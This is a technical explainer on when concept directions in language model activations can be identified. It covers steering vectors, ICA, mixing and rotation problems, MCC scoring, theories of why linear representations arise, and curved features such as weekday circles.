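# Identifiable linear concepts and steering directions in foundation model representations

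## What it means to identify a concept direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Many human concepts, such as a text's language, sentiment or truthfulness, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Knowing a concept's direction makes it possible to read the concept off the model's internal state, or to change the concept by moving the state along that direction. Identifiability theory studies when the data determine such a direction. When they don't, even an analyst with unlimited text and unlimited access to the internal states could mistake a blend of several concepts for the concept itself, because both fit the data equally well. Statisticians worked on this problem for decades before language models existed, and since 2024 several groups have applied their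 results to these models in a field called causal representation learning.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates in turn. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes it as $h_{\ell,p}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for a text $x$, layer $\ell$ and position $p$, where $d$ is typically a few thousand.

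A steering vector $v$ has the same length as an activation. While the model generates text, a small piece of added code replaces the activation by

$$h_{\ell,p}(x) + \alpha v,$$

and the later layers carry on from the altered state. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were, so an engineer can switch the intervention on and off at will.

The usual recipe for $v$ needs two sets of prompts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The engineer runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

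$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right).$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common version in which $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the appended answer, one matching the target behaviour and the other not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the main variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many, and Inference-Time Intervention applies the same idea to the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Another method uses the first principal component of the differences instead of their mean.

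The direction that each of these recipes produces depends on what else differs between the two sets. If the matching answer were always option "A", the mean difference would contain a direction for the letter A, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) shuffles the option letters before extraction. Other differences are harder to remove by shuffling. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, lexical overlap, answer format and task framing as properties that often vary with the intended concept.

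A little algebra shows what such a difference does to the vector. Suppose that activations are a linear function of the concepts, an assumption with a literature of its own, so that $z = Ac = \sum_k c_k a_k$, where $c_k$ is the value of concept $k$ and $a_k$ is the corresponding column of the matrix $A$. The mean difference is then

$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar c_k^{\,+} - \bar c_k^{\,-}\right) a_k .$$

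Suppose the French prompts in a collection average 1 unit more "French" than the English ones and, because of their source, 0.4 units more formal. Subtracting the mean English representation from the mean French one gives $a_{\text{French}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{formal}}$, so adding this vector to make a text French also makes it more formal. More prompts from the same source would reduce sampling noise but leave the formality component unchanged. An engineer could remove that component by using prompts matched for formality, but would first have to suspect that formality differed between the two groups.

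### Identifiability and its two grades

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition of identifiability. A statistical model is a family of distributions $P_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if no two settings produce the same distribution, that is, if $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ implies $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. This definition assumes that the entire distribution is known, as if the data were infinite, so it does not depend on sample size or algorithm.

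Their review illustrates this with a coin. If the model's only parameter is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses would determine it. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and printing "heads" whenever the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so the ratio is identifiable but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ individually are not. For example, the probability is 84% both when $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and when $\mu = \sigma = 2$, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases.

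Data cannot determine the order or scale of concepts. Formality could come first or seventh in a list, and it could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Theorists therefore prove identifiability "up to" a stated class of transformations rather than strict uniqueness. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) write $g$ for the unknown process that turns concepts into observations and $f$ for the learned encoder, the function that turns observations into estimated concepts. The encoder identifies the concepts up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ if the composite $f \circ g$, which maps true concept values to learned ones, belongs to $\mathcal{G}$. Two classes matter most for steering.

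- Permutation-scaling identifiability means $\hat c = PDc$, where $P$ reorders the concepts and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales each one. Every learned dimension is a multiple of exactly one concept.
- Linear identifiability means $\hat c = Lc$ for some invertible matrix $L$, possibly with a constant added. The learned dimensions together contain all the information, but any one of them may be a mixture.

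The same paper uses the example of an electrical circuit, where the quantities to recover are temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. An encoder that returns $(2T, -R, 0.5I, 3V)$ reaches the stronger grade. If each output instead combines all four quantities, the encoder reaches only the weaker grade, even though anyone who knew $L$ could recover the originals with a few lines of algebra.

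Nobody does know $L$, and for steering that is serious. Since $z = Ac = (AL^{-1})\hat c$, the vector that goes with learned dimension $k$ is

$$\sum_j (L^{-1})_{jk}\, a_j ,$$

and adding it to an activation moves every concept whose coefficient in the sum is not zero. Only if $L$ is a permutation-scaling matrix does the sum shrink to a single term. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, accordingly treat linear identifiability as a halfway stage: it does not yield single-concept steering vectors without further labelled examples. Where labels exist, the weaker grade is worth a good deal more, because an ordinary regression of the labels on $\hat c$ can undo the mixing.

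Some ambiguity about a concept's direction remains however many labels there are. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) represents a concept as a vector $a$ in an unobserved latent space. The concept's value on a data point is the inner product $\langle a, Z\rangle$ with that point's latent vector $Z$. For any invertible matrix $T$, this equals $\langle Ta, T^{-\top}Z\rangle$, so we can transform all the directions and latent vectors together without changing any concept values. A direction therefore has meaning only relative to a coordinate system. This is less of a problem in language models, where we can observe the activation space and the unknown part is the matrix $A$ that places concepts in it.

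### Two concepts and a rotation of 45 degrees

The gap between the two grades already appears with two concepts. Let $c_1$ measure how French a text is and $c_2$ how formal, and suppose that the two are independent standard Gaussian variables. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

which rotates the coordinate axes by 45 degrees. Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. For jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians as well. The density makes the reason plain: $p(c) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|c\|^2\right)$ depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves distances.

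At the level of activations the two descriptions are

$$z = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 = u_1\,\frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt2} + u_2\,\frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both descriptions fit every activation the model will ever produce, and each uses two independent Gaussian variables. An analyst who settles on the second will report $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ as a steering vector, and adding it raises "French" and "formal" by 0.71 each. Any other angle would have fitted just as well. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the failure by counting equations and unknowns. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, but a covariance matrix for $n$ variables has only about $n^2/2$ distinct entries, while the mixing matrix has $n^2$ unknowns. For $n = 2$, that gives three equations for four unknowns, which leaves the angle undetermined.

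The same problem arises when the variances differ; equal variances only simplify the arithmetic. If formality had variance 4, the analyst could first halve it to give it variance 1, since the scale is a free choice, and then rotate as before.

The Gaussian shape, however, is essential. If the two concepts are instead independent uniform variables, the data fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. In the rotated coordinates, the square stands on a corner. When $u_1$ takes its largest value, $u_2$ must be zero, so the rotated variables depend on each other and the analyst can see that the rotation was wrong. More generally, two different mixtures of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian, a fact that *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) describes as remarkable.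 Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, relies on this result. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the model requires independent sources, an invertible mixing matrix and at most one Gaussian source, and under these conditions it recovers the sources up to order and scale.

### The mean correlation coefficient

When researchers know the true concepts, as they do with synthetic data, they can check which grade a method has reached. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes as

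$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left|\mathrm{corr}\left(c_j, \hat c_{\pi(j)}\right)\right| ,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one matchings between the $d$ true concepts and the $d$ learned dimensions. The matching matters because a method that recovers two independent concepts perfectly but lists them in reverse would otherwise score zero, a case that *ICE-BeeM* (2020) works through. Absolute values take care of signs, and correlation ignores scale, so a score of 1 corresponds to permutation-scaling identifiability.

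In the rotated example, each $u$ has a correlation of $\pm 1/\sqrt2 \approx \pm 0.71$ with each concept. Every matching gives the same average, so the MCC is 0.71. Another common score, $R^2$, measures how well a linear regression predicts the true concepts from all the learned dimensions. Here it is 1, because $c_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$ exactly. $R^2$ therefore tests for linear identifiability and cannot detect the mixing.

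An MCC of 0.71 is worse than it sounds, because it is the lowest score that a pure rotation of two independent concepts can produce, reached at 45 degrees. A rotation of 20 degrees scores 0.94, but the resulting steering vector is $0.94\,a_1 + 0.34\,a_2$, which moves the unwanted concept by more than a third as much as the intended one.

Correlated concepts distort the score further. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ have correlation $\rho$, their equal mixture $c_1 + c_2$ has a correlation of $(1+\rho)/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$ with each of them. This rises from 0.71 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.8$, even though the concepts are mixed equally in both cases. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues derive a general version of the effect, in which the MCC of a linearly mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation between concepts approaches 1. The 45-degree rotation is an exception because its second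 coordinate is a pure difference, whose correlation with either concept falls towards zero, but the limit holds for mixing matrices without such a row. Small samples also inflate MCC. In their experiments, pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 with half as many learned dimensions as examples, because the search for the best matching picks out chance correlations. Scoring 4,096-dimensional activations on a few hundred sentences has the same problem, with a much higher ratio of dimensions to examples.

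Even a sound correlation score measures only how well dimensions track concepts, while steering depends on what happens when someone changes those dimensions. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how the two are related in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences from a grammar that fixed each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Correlational scores suggested that most learned features responded to a single concept. They then steered with the best-correlated feature for each concept and divided the change in that concept's value by the sum of the changes in the values of all unrelated concepts. On Pythia-70M, with nearly uncorrelated concepts, the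 average ratio was between 0.29 and 0.84, depending on the kind of autoencoder. The target concept may still have changed more than any other, because the denominator sums several changes, but the side effects were larger than the researchers had expected from the correlational scores.

### Causal representation learning

Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to recover the variables that generated raw data such as images or text. Unlike ordinary representation learning, it requires the recovered variables to behave as causes, so that one can predict the effects of intervening on them. Identifiability is central to the field because if a recovered variable is a mixture of the original ones, intervening on it changes several of them at once.

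Nonlinear ICA assumes independent sources, as linear ICA does, but lets the observations be any smooth invertible function of them, $x = f(s)$. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that if $f$ is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than the order and scale of the sources. For two observed variables $(x_1, x_2)$, the construction, which goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with its percentile among all data points that share the same $x_1$. This percentile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so it is independent of $x_1$. Starting with another function of the data in place of $x_1$ can give a different independent pair. Requiring non-Gaussian sources helps in linear ICA but not here, because each variable can be stretched afterwards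 to have any distribution. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that widely used deep generative models, whose latent variables follow one fixed distribution, are not identifiable either.

If activations are linear in concepts, language models avoid the worst of this problem, because the unknown function from concepts to activations is only a matrix. But the solution for the linear case can't be used here because it requires independent concepts, and in real text French and formality, or truthfulness and harmlessness, tend to occur together. Identifying the right coordinates therefore requires information other than independence. The literature offers three main sources, and the rotated Gaussians illustrate how each one works.

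One way to rule out the rotation is to collect data in several environments, meaning datasets gathered under different conditions. Suppose that in a second collection of texts the variance of "French" is 4 while that of formality is still 1. The concepts remain independent in the true coordinates, but the covariance in the rotated ones is now $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so the rotation no longer fits. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the second collection would not have helped. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) states the general requirement that the variable marking the environment must have a strong and diverse enough effect on the sources. Under that condition, even the nonlinear problem can be solved, up to the order of the sources and a separate distortion of each. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues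 is a result of this kind, with texts selected for particular concepts as the environments.

Paired observations provide another kind of information. If two texts differ only in language, the difference between their activations is a multiple of $a_1$, which gives the direction for language. Contrastive steering vectors already rely on this, with a person judging that the pairs differ only in the intended concept. Identifying a direction is harder when several concepts change between the two texts and nobody knows which ones.

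Sparsity can then distinguish the true coordinates from the rotated ones, provided that few concepts change at a time. A change in language alone is $(1, 0)$ in the true coordinates and $(0.71, -0.71)$ in the rotated ones, so an analyst who looks for the coordinates with the fewest nonzero changes per pair will reject the rotation. The sparse shift autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues combine pairs and sparsity in this way. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts the mixing function itself and obtains identifiability without environments or pairs. For shifts between texts, sparsity can favor the wrong coordinates if the pairs are not varied enough. If every pair that becomes more French also becomes more formal by the same amount, the change is $(1, 1)$ in the true coordinates but has the sparser form $(1.41, 0)$ in the rotated ones.

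## Why activations might be linear in concepts

Selecting texts by concept and comparing paired texts can each rule out a rotated set of concepts, but the two methods at the centre of this field also need linearity to do so. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues write the assumption as

$$z = f(g(c)) = Ac .$$

As before, $c$ contains the concept values and $A$ is the matrix with columns $a_k$. Let $g$ be the unknown process that turns concept values into words, and let $f$ be the language model up to the layer and token where an analyst reads the activation $z$. Neither $g$ nor $f$ is close to linear, so the linearity assumption applies only to their composition. Rajendran and colleagues assume linearity in its reading form, through inner products with latent vectors.

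A derivative makes it clear how much the equation claims:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial c_k} = a_k ,$$

with no $c$ on the right-hand side. Making a text one unit more formal must shift the activation by the same vector whether the text is French or English, and whether it was casual or stiff to begin with. Adding a constant to $Ac$ would do no harm, because it cancels in differences. Recovering $c$ from $z$ also requires the columns of $A$ to be linearly independent, so there can't be more concepts than dimensions.

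### Reading, steering and an inner product

The assumption is one version of the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three senses of "linear" and worked out how they connect at the last layer. There the model compares its activation $h(x)$ for a text $x$ with a fixed output vector $w(y)$ for each token $y$ (some papers call $w(y)$ the unembedding):

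$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(h(x)^\top w(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(h(x)^\top w(y')\right)} .$$

In the subspace sense, a binary concept such as male/female is linear if the vector differences between pairs of words that differ only in that concept all point in the same direction. For example, $w(\text{queen}) - w(\text{king})$ and $w(\text{woman}) - w(\text{man})$ would both be positive multiples of one vector $u$. In the measurement sense, a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. In the intervention sense, adding some vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others.

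Measurement follows from the subspace sense in one line. Dividing two probabilities cancels the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen} \mid x)}{p(\text{king} \mid x)} = h(x)^\top\left(w(\text{queen}) - w(\text{king})\right) = \alpha\, h(x)^\top u ,$$

where $\alpha > 0$ depends on the word pair but $u$ does not. Adding a vector $v$ to $h(x)$ changes this log ratio by $\alpha\, v^\top u$. A steering vector for concept $W$ therefore needs $v^\top u_W > 0$, and it needs $v^\top u_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that can vary freely of $W$. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and English/French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, while English/French and English/Russian are not.

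The reading direction $u_W$ need not satisfy the second condition, so Park and colleagues use a matrix $M$ to convert it into a steering vector. They choose $M$ to make separable concepts orthogonal, $u_W^\top M u_Z = 0$, so that $v_W = M u_W$ meets both conditions. The ordinary inner product is unsuitable because the training objective doesn't determine the angles between concept directions. As with the latent vectors of Rajendran and colleagues, a joint change of coordinates, here for output vectors and activations, can change those angles while preserving every inner product $h(x)^\top w(y)$ and so every probability. To find $M$ without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This determines $M$ except for one free scale per dimension. They set those scales to 1, which makes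 $M$ the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors.

They tested the construction on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs. For every concept except thing/part, the pairs aligned with a common direction far better than random word pairs did. The French/Spanish direction, estimated from single words, separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male/female direction did not. When they added the male/female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" at a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell to fifth. At a strength of 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five.

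The alignment of word pairs is evidence for linearity because the method does not guarantee it. The reported orthogonality is weaker evidence because two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. A follow-up by Park and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represented categories as polytopes, solids whose corners are the category's members. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examined both papers and reported that the orthogonality and the polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not.

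Park and colleagues define linearity and derive its consequences, but they do not prove that a trained model has it. They leave intermediate layers to future work.

### What equal predictions imply

One reason to expect some kind of linear regularity is that the last step of a language model is itself linear in the activation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this to compare two models that assign the same probability to every next token after every text. Write $h, w$ for one model and $h', w'$ for the other, both with activations of dimension $M$. Equal probabilities have equal ratios, and taking logarithms gives, for any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$,

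$$\left(w'(y_A) - w'(y_B)\right)^\top h'(x) = \left(w(y_A) - w(y_B)\right)^\top h(x) .$$

Now take $M$ such pairs of tokens and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. The $M$ equations become $L'^\top h'(x) = L^\top h(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$h'(x) = \left(L L'^{-1}\right)^\top h(x) .$$

The same matrix works for every text, so the activations of the two models are linear transformations of each other.

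The invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, requires $M$ linearly independent differences and therefore at least $M + 1$ tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and activations of one or two thousand dimensions, so it has far more tokens than the condition requires. Roeder and colleagues add that exact linear dependence has probability zero under random initialisation.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a score that equals 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of another. Activations were much more similar across the models at the last layer than at three earlier layers. The theorem does not cover this comparison, because the four models differ in width and do not make identical predictions, but the result is what one would expect from it.

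This derivation does not involve concepts. If one model stored the days of the week on a circle, every equivalent model would store them on an ellipse, because an invertible linear map can stretch a circle but not flatten it into a line. The theorem implies that equivalent models share the same structure up to such a map, whether or not that structure is linear in concepts.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) made this precise and dropped the diversity condition. Suppose activations have three dimensions but all differences between output vectors lie in a plane. The component of $h(x)$ perpendicular to the plane then has no effect on any probability, and a second model could replace it with an arbitrary nonlinear function of the text. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models, even of different widths, make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear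 map connects the parts of their activations and output vectors that do affect the probabilities.

To determine which linear properties hold across equivalent models, they define linearity through questions. Take a text $s$ and append a query $q$ such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the query linearly if an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) takes $h(s)$, the activation for $s$ alone, to the part of the activation for $s$ followed by $q$ that determines the relative probabilities of the relevant replies. A linear probe on $h(s)$ can then reproduce the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the directions involved lie within the parts that affect predictions, this property holds in every equivalent model or in none, because an affine map remains affine after an invertible linear change of coordinates.

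Parallel differences are less secure. Marconato and colleagues show that the differences easy/easiest and lucky/luckiest are parallel, within the part that matters, exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \log\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

with the same $\beta \neq 0$ for every text $s$. Outside that part, two equivalent models can disagree about whether the vectors are parallel. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot whole activations. Marconato and colleagues infer that the unconstrained components must be small in practice, either because the diversity condition happens to hold or because training and architecture favour such solutions. The theorem itself supplies no reason.

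The proofs of these results apply only to the last layer. More nonlinear layers follow a middle layer, so a model could store its middle activations in a distorted form and have the next layer undo the distortion without changing the predictions. Engineers usually steer at middle layers, where the evidence for linearity has to come from experiments, including those that Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues ran on different layers.

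### When predictions are only nearly equal

No two trained models make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder's theorem is useful in practice only if it holds approximately for models whose predictions are close. The usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' activations remain far from linearly related.

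A square is enough to see how. Let four tokens A, B, C and D have output vectors of length $\rho$ pointing north, east, south and west, and let every text that continues with a given token have an activation of length 1 in that token's direction. Build a second model by swapping the places of B and C, moving output vectors and activations together. In the first model the activations for A and C are opposite, so a linear map would have to send them to opposite vectors. In the second they are at right angles, so no linear map connects the two models. Both nevertheless predict the correct token with probability

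$$\frac{e^\rho}{e^\rho + 2 + e^{-\rho}} ,$$

which is 98.7% for $\rho = 5$ and 99.99% for $\rho = 10$. The KL divergence falls from 0.033 to 0.00045, while the activations stay where they were.

The models disagree only about which wrong token is the least likely. KL divergence gives such tokens almost no weight, but Roeder and colleagues' derivation relies on the log ratios of all tokens, however improbable. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how much the log ratios vary, and prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the activations is at most $2M\epsilon$. The bound loosens as the activations get wider.

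The problem also appeared in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, Nielsen and colleagues found classifiers with similarly good accuracy but substantially different representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer in both predictions and representations. The counterexample fits image classification better than text, because each image has one correct label, whereas many words can follow most sentences and a language model has to get their relative probabilities right. This may partly protect language models, but it does not protect the log ratios of very rare continuations, which the training loss barely constrains.

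### Where linear concepts could come from

Proving that concepts themselves are linear requires a model of how concepts produce text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models each token as a complete setting of $m$ yes/no concepts, which may depend on one another. A text fixes some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open until the next word, "king" or "queen", settles it.

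Their simpler argument starts from the odds. Fix a concept $i$ and let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the output vectors of two tokens that differ only in $i$, where $c$ records what they share. Suppose the model has learned that, after any text $x$ that leaves $i$ open, the odds between the two tokens equal the overall odds of the concept. Then $h(x)^\top \Delta_c$ is the same number for every $c$, and hence

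$$h(x)^\top\left(\Delta_c - \Delta_{c'}\right) = 0 .$$

The differences for king/queen and man/woman must therefore agree in every direction that such activations span. The condition holds for independent concepts but often fails for real ones, because a text about royalty or nursing changes the probability of each gender even when it doesn't determine which one is meant. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

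Jiang and colleagues' other argument is about training and does not require matching odds. After a text that settles the concept, the contrary token has probability zero, which a softmax can only approach by letting an inner product grow without limit. They study this part of the problem separately, using two contexts that fix the concept to "yes" and "no" and a loss that falls exponentially with the inner products. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to converge to the direction that separates the two activations by the widest margin. The two activations are the same for every token pair, so all the differences $\Delta_c$ converge to that direction and the cosines between them tend to 1. If the activations are also trained, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length, the difference between the two activations aligns with the same direction.

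The theorem covers a small piece of next-token prediction. Its model is a lookup table that assigns a free vector to each context and token, with no layers in between. In simulations of the full task with 3 to 7 concepts, the average cosine between output differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, even when the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated. The agreement was weaker in LLaMA-2, where Jiang and colleagues averaged activation differences over translated sentence pairs and compared the results with the directions from Park's 27 word-pair concepts. Cosines were higher for matching languages than for unrelated concepts, but well below those in the simulations. One explanation they offer is that abstract concepts may not occupy a single dimension.

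Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that tokens reveal their concepts. They also treat both concepts and text as discrete, where Rajendran and colleagues treat both as continuous. The next token $y$ depends on the text only through the concepts, so Bayes' rule gives, for every combination of concept values $c$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y) .$$

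Averaging over $p(c \mid y)$ and subtracting the same expression for a reference token $y_0$ yields

$$h(x)^\top\left(w(y) - w(y_0)\right) = \sum_c \left[p(c \mid y) - p(c \mid y_0)\right]\log p(c \mid x) + \text{constant} - r(x) ,$$

where $r(x)$ collects the terms in $\log p(c \mid x, y)$ and $\log p(c \mid x, y_0)$. Stacking these equations for several tokens and inverting a matrix, as Roeder and colleagues do, gives

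$$h(x) \approx A\left[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\right]_i + b .$$

The last-layer activation is approximately linear in the log posterior probabilities of all combinations of concept values, given the text. The proof assumes that the model has learned the true next-token distribution and that the diversity condition holds. To make $r(x)$ vanish, Liu and colleagues also assume that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts, that the distributions $p(c \mid y)$ for the chosen tokens are close to one another, and that swapping one chosen token for another hardly changes $\log p(c \mid x, y)$.

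Requiring the distributions to be close shrinks the signal along with the error, because the differences $p(c \mid y) - p(c \mid y_0)$ are also the coefficients of the log posteriors. The theorem controls the absolute size of the error but not its size relative to the signal. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families were consistent with the linear form.

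Their formula is not yet $z = Ac$. With 20 binary concepts there are about a million combinations, far more than an activation has dimensions. The formula simplifies, however, if the concepts are independent given the text. The log posterior is then a sum with one term per concept, the coefficients for "yes" and "no" are equal and opposite, and what remains is

$$h(x) \approx \sum_k a_k \log\frac{p(c_k = 1 \mid x)}{p(c_k = 0 \mid x)} + b .$$

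This is the linear assumption with a constant added, where the "value" of a concept is its log-odds. On this reading, a coordinate for French measures how strongly the text indicates that French comes next, and a steering vector adds evidence for French. If the concepts are not independent given the text, the sum has extra terms. For example, if a text will almost certainly continue in either formal French or casual English, the activation has a component for the combination of French and formality that their separate directions do not account for.

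### Circles, curves and interactions

Quantities that wrap around provide the clearest counterexamples to the idea that each concept has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that don't reduce to single directions and found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another, so the circles are not just an artifact of how the activations were plotted.

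Let the days sit at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, so that day number $t$ has the position

$$z = a_1\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7} + a_2\sin\frac{2\pi t}{7} ,$$

with $a_1$ and $a_2$ perpendicular and of length 1. The derivative with respect to $t$ now depends on $t$. Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives a vector for "one day later" that works on Monday. Adding it to Friday gives a point outside the circle, at a distance of 1.32 from the centre, whose direction is closest to Thursday's. The intervention has moved the day backwards.

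Counting the cosine and the sine as two concepts makes $z = Ac$ hold exactly, but these concepts do not meet the requirements of the identifiability results. Neither can take an arbitrary value while the other stays fixed, because their squares must add up to 1. Rotating the circle also gives an equally good pair of coordinates, so no single pair of directions is the right one. An analyst may be able to identify the plane, but permutation-scaling identifiability within it has no clear meaning.

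Researchers are still investigating how closely real weekday representations resemble a ring. A point between Monday and Tuesday could mean that the model represents something between the two days, or only that the surrounding text has shifted the representation of Monday. To tell these apart, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) collected 49,678 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the seven days while keeping the preceding text. If the days are seven separate points and context adds its own shift, six ordinary directions are enough to represent them all, and the linear assumption still holds with "day" as a category instead of a number.

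That defence is harder to make for quantities that vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied a single quantity within fixed sentence templates and found that the activations traced curves in several domains. The researchers then steered along the curves by interpolating smoothly between the average activations for neighbouring values. On tasks such as naming a colour from its code or describing a temperature in words, the model's answers changed smoothly and predictably. A fixed steering vector would follow the tangent to such a curve and move away from the curve as the steering strength increased.

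Representations may bend because a curve can separate many values using few dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to keep count of characters. The model represents the count along a rippled curve. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would lie close together unless the line were very long, and giving each count its own dimension would use up the available dimensions. The paper argues that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the optimal compromise. If so, curvature should be common wherever a model has to distinguish many values of one quantity.

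A curve through a $k$-dimensional subspace has the form $z = A\varphi(c)$, where $\varphi$ maps the value $c$ of one concept to $k$ coordinates. The activation is linear in these coordinates but not in $c$, and the coordinates change together because they all depend on $c$. A method that returns one direction per coordinate would split the concept across $k$ directions, and moving along only one of them would produce an activation that no text produces.

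Concepts can also interact. The simplest case is

$$z = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + c_1 c_2\, a_{12} ,$$

where the derivative with respect to $c_1$ is $a_1 + c_2 a_{12}$, so the right steering vector for French depends on how formal the text is. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examines how models represent the mean and the standard deviation of a distribution, considers whether the effects of the two simply add, and raises nonlinear interaction between them as a possibility. The paper also describes a curved geometry in which the best reading direction rotates as the mean changes, so that a probe needs at least two dimensions.

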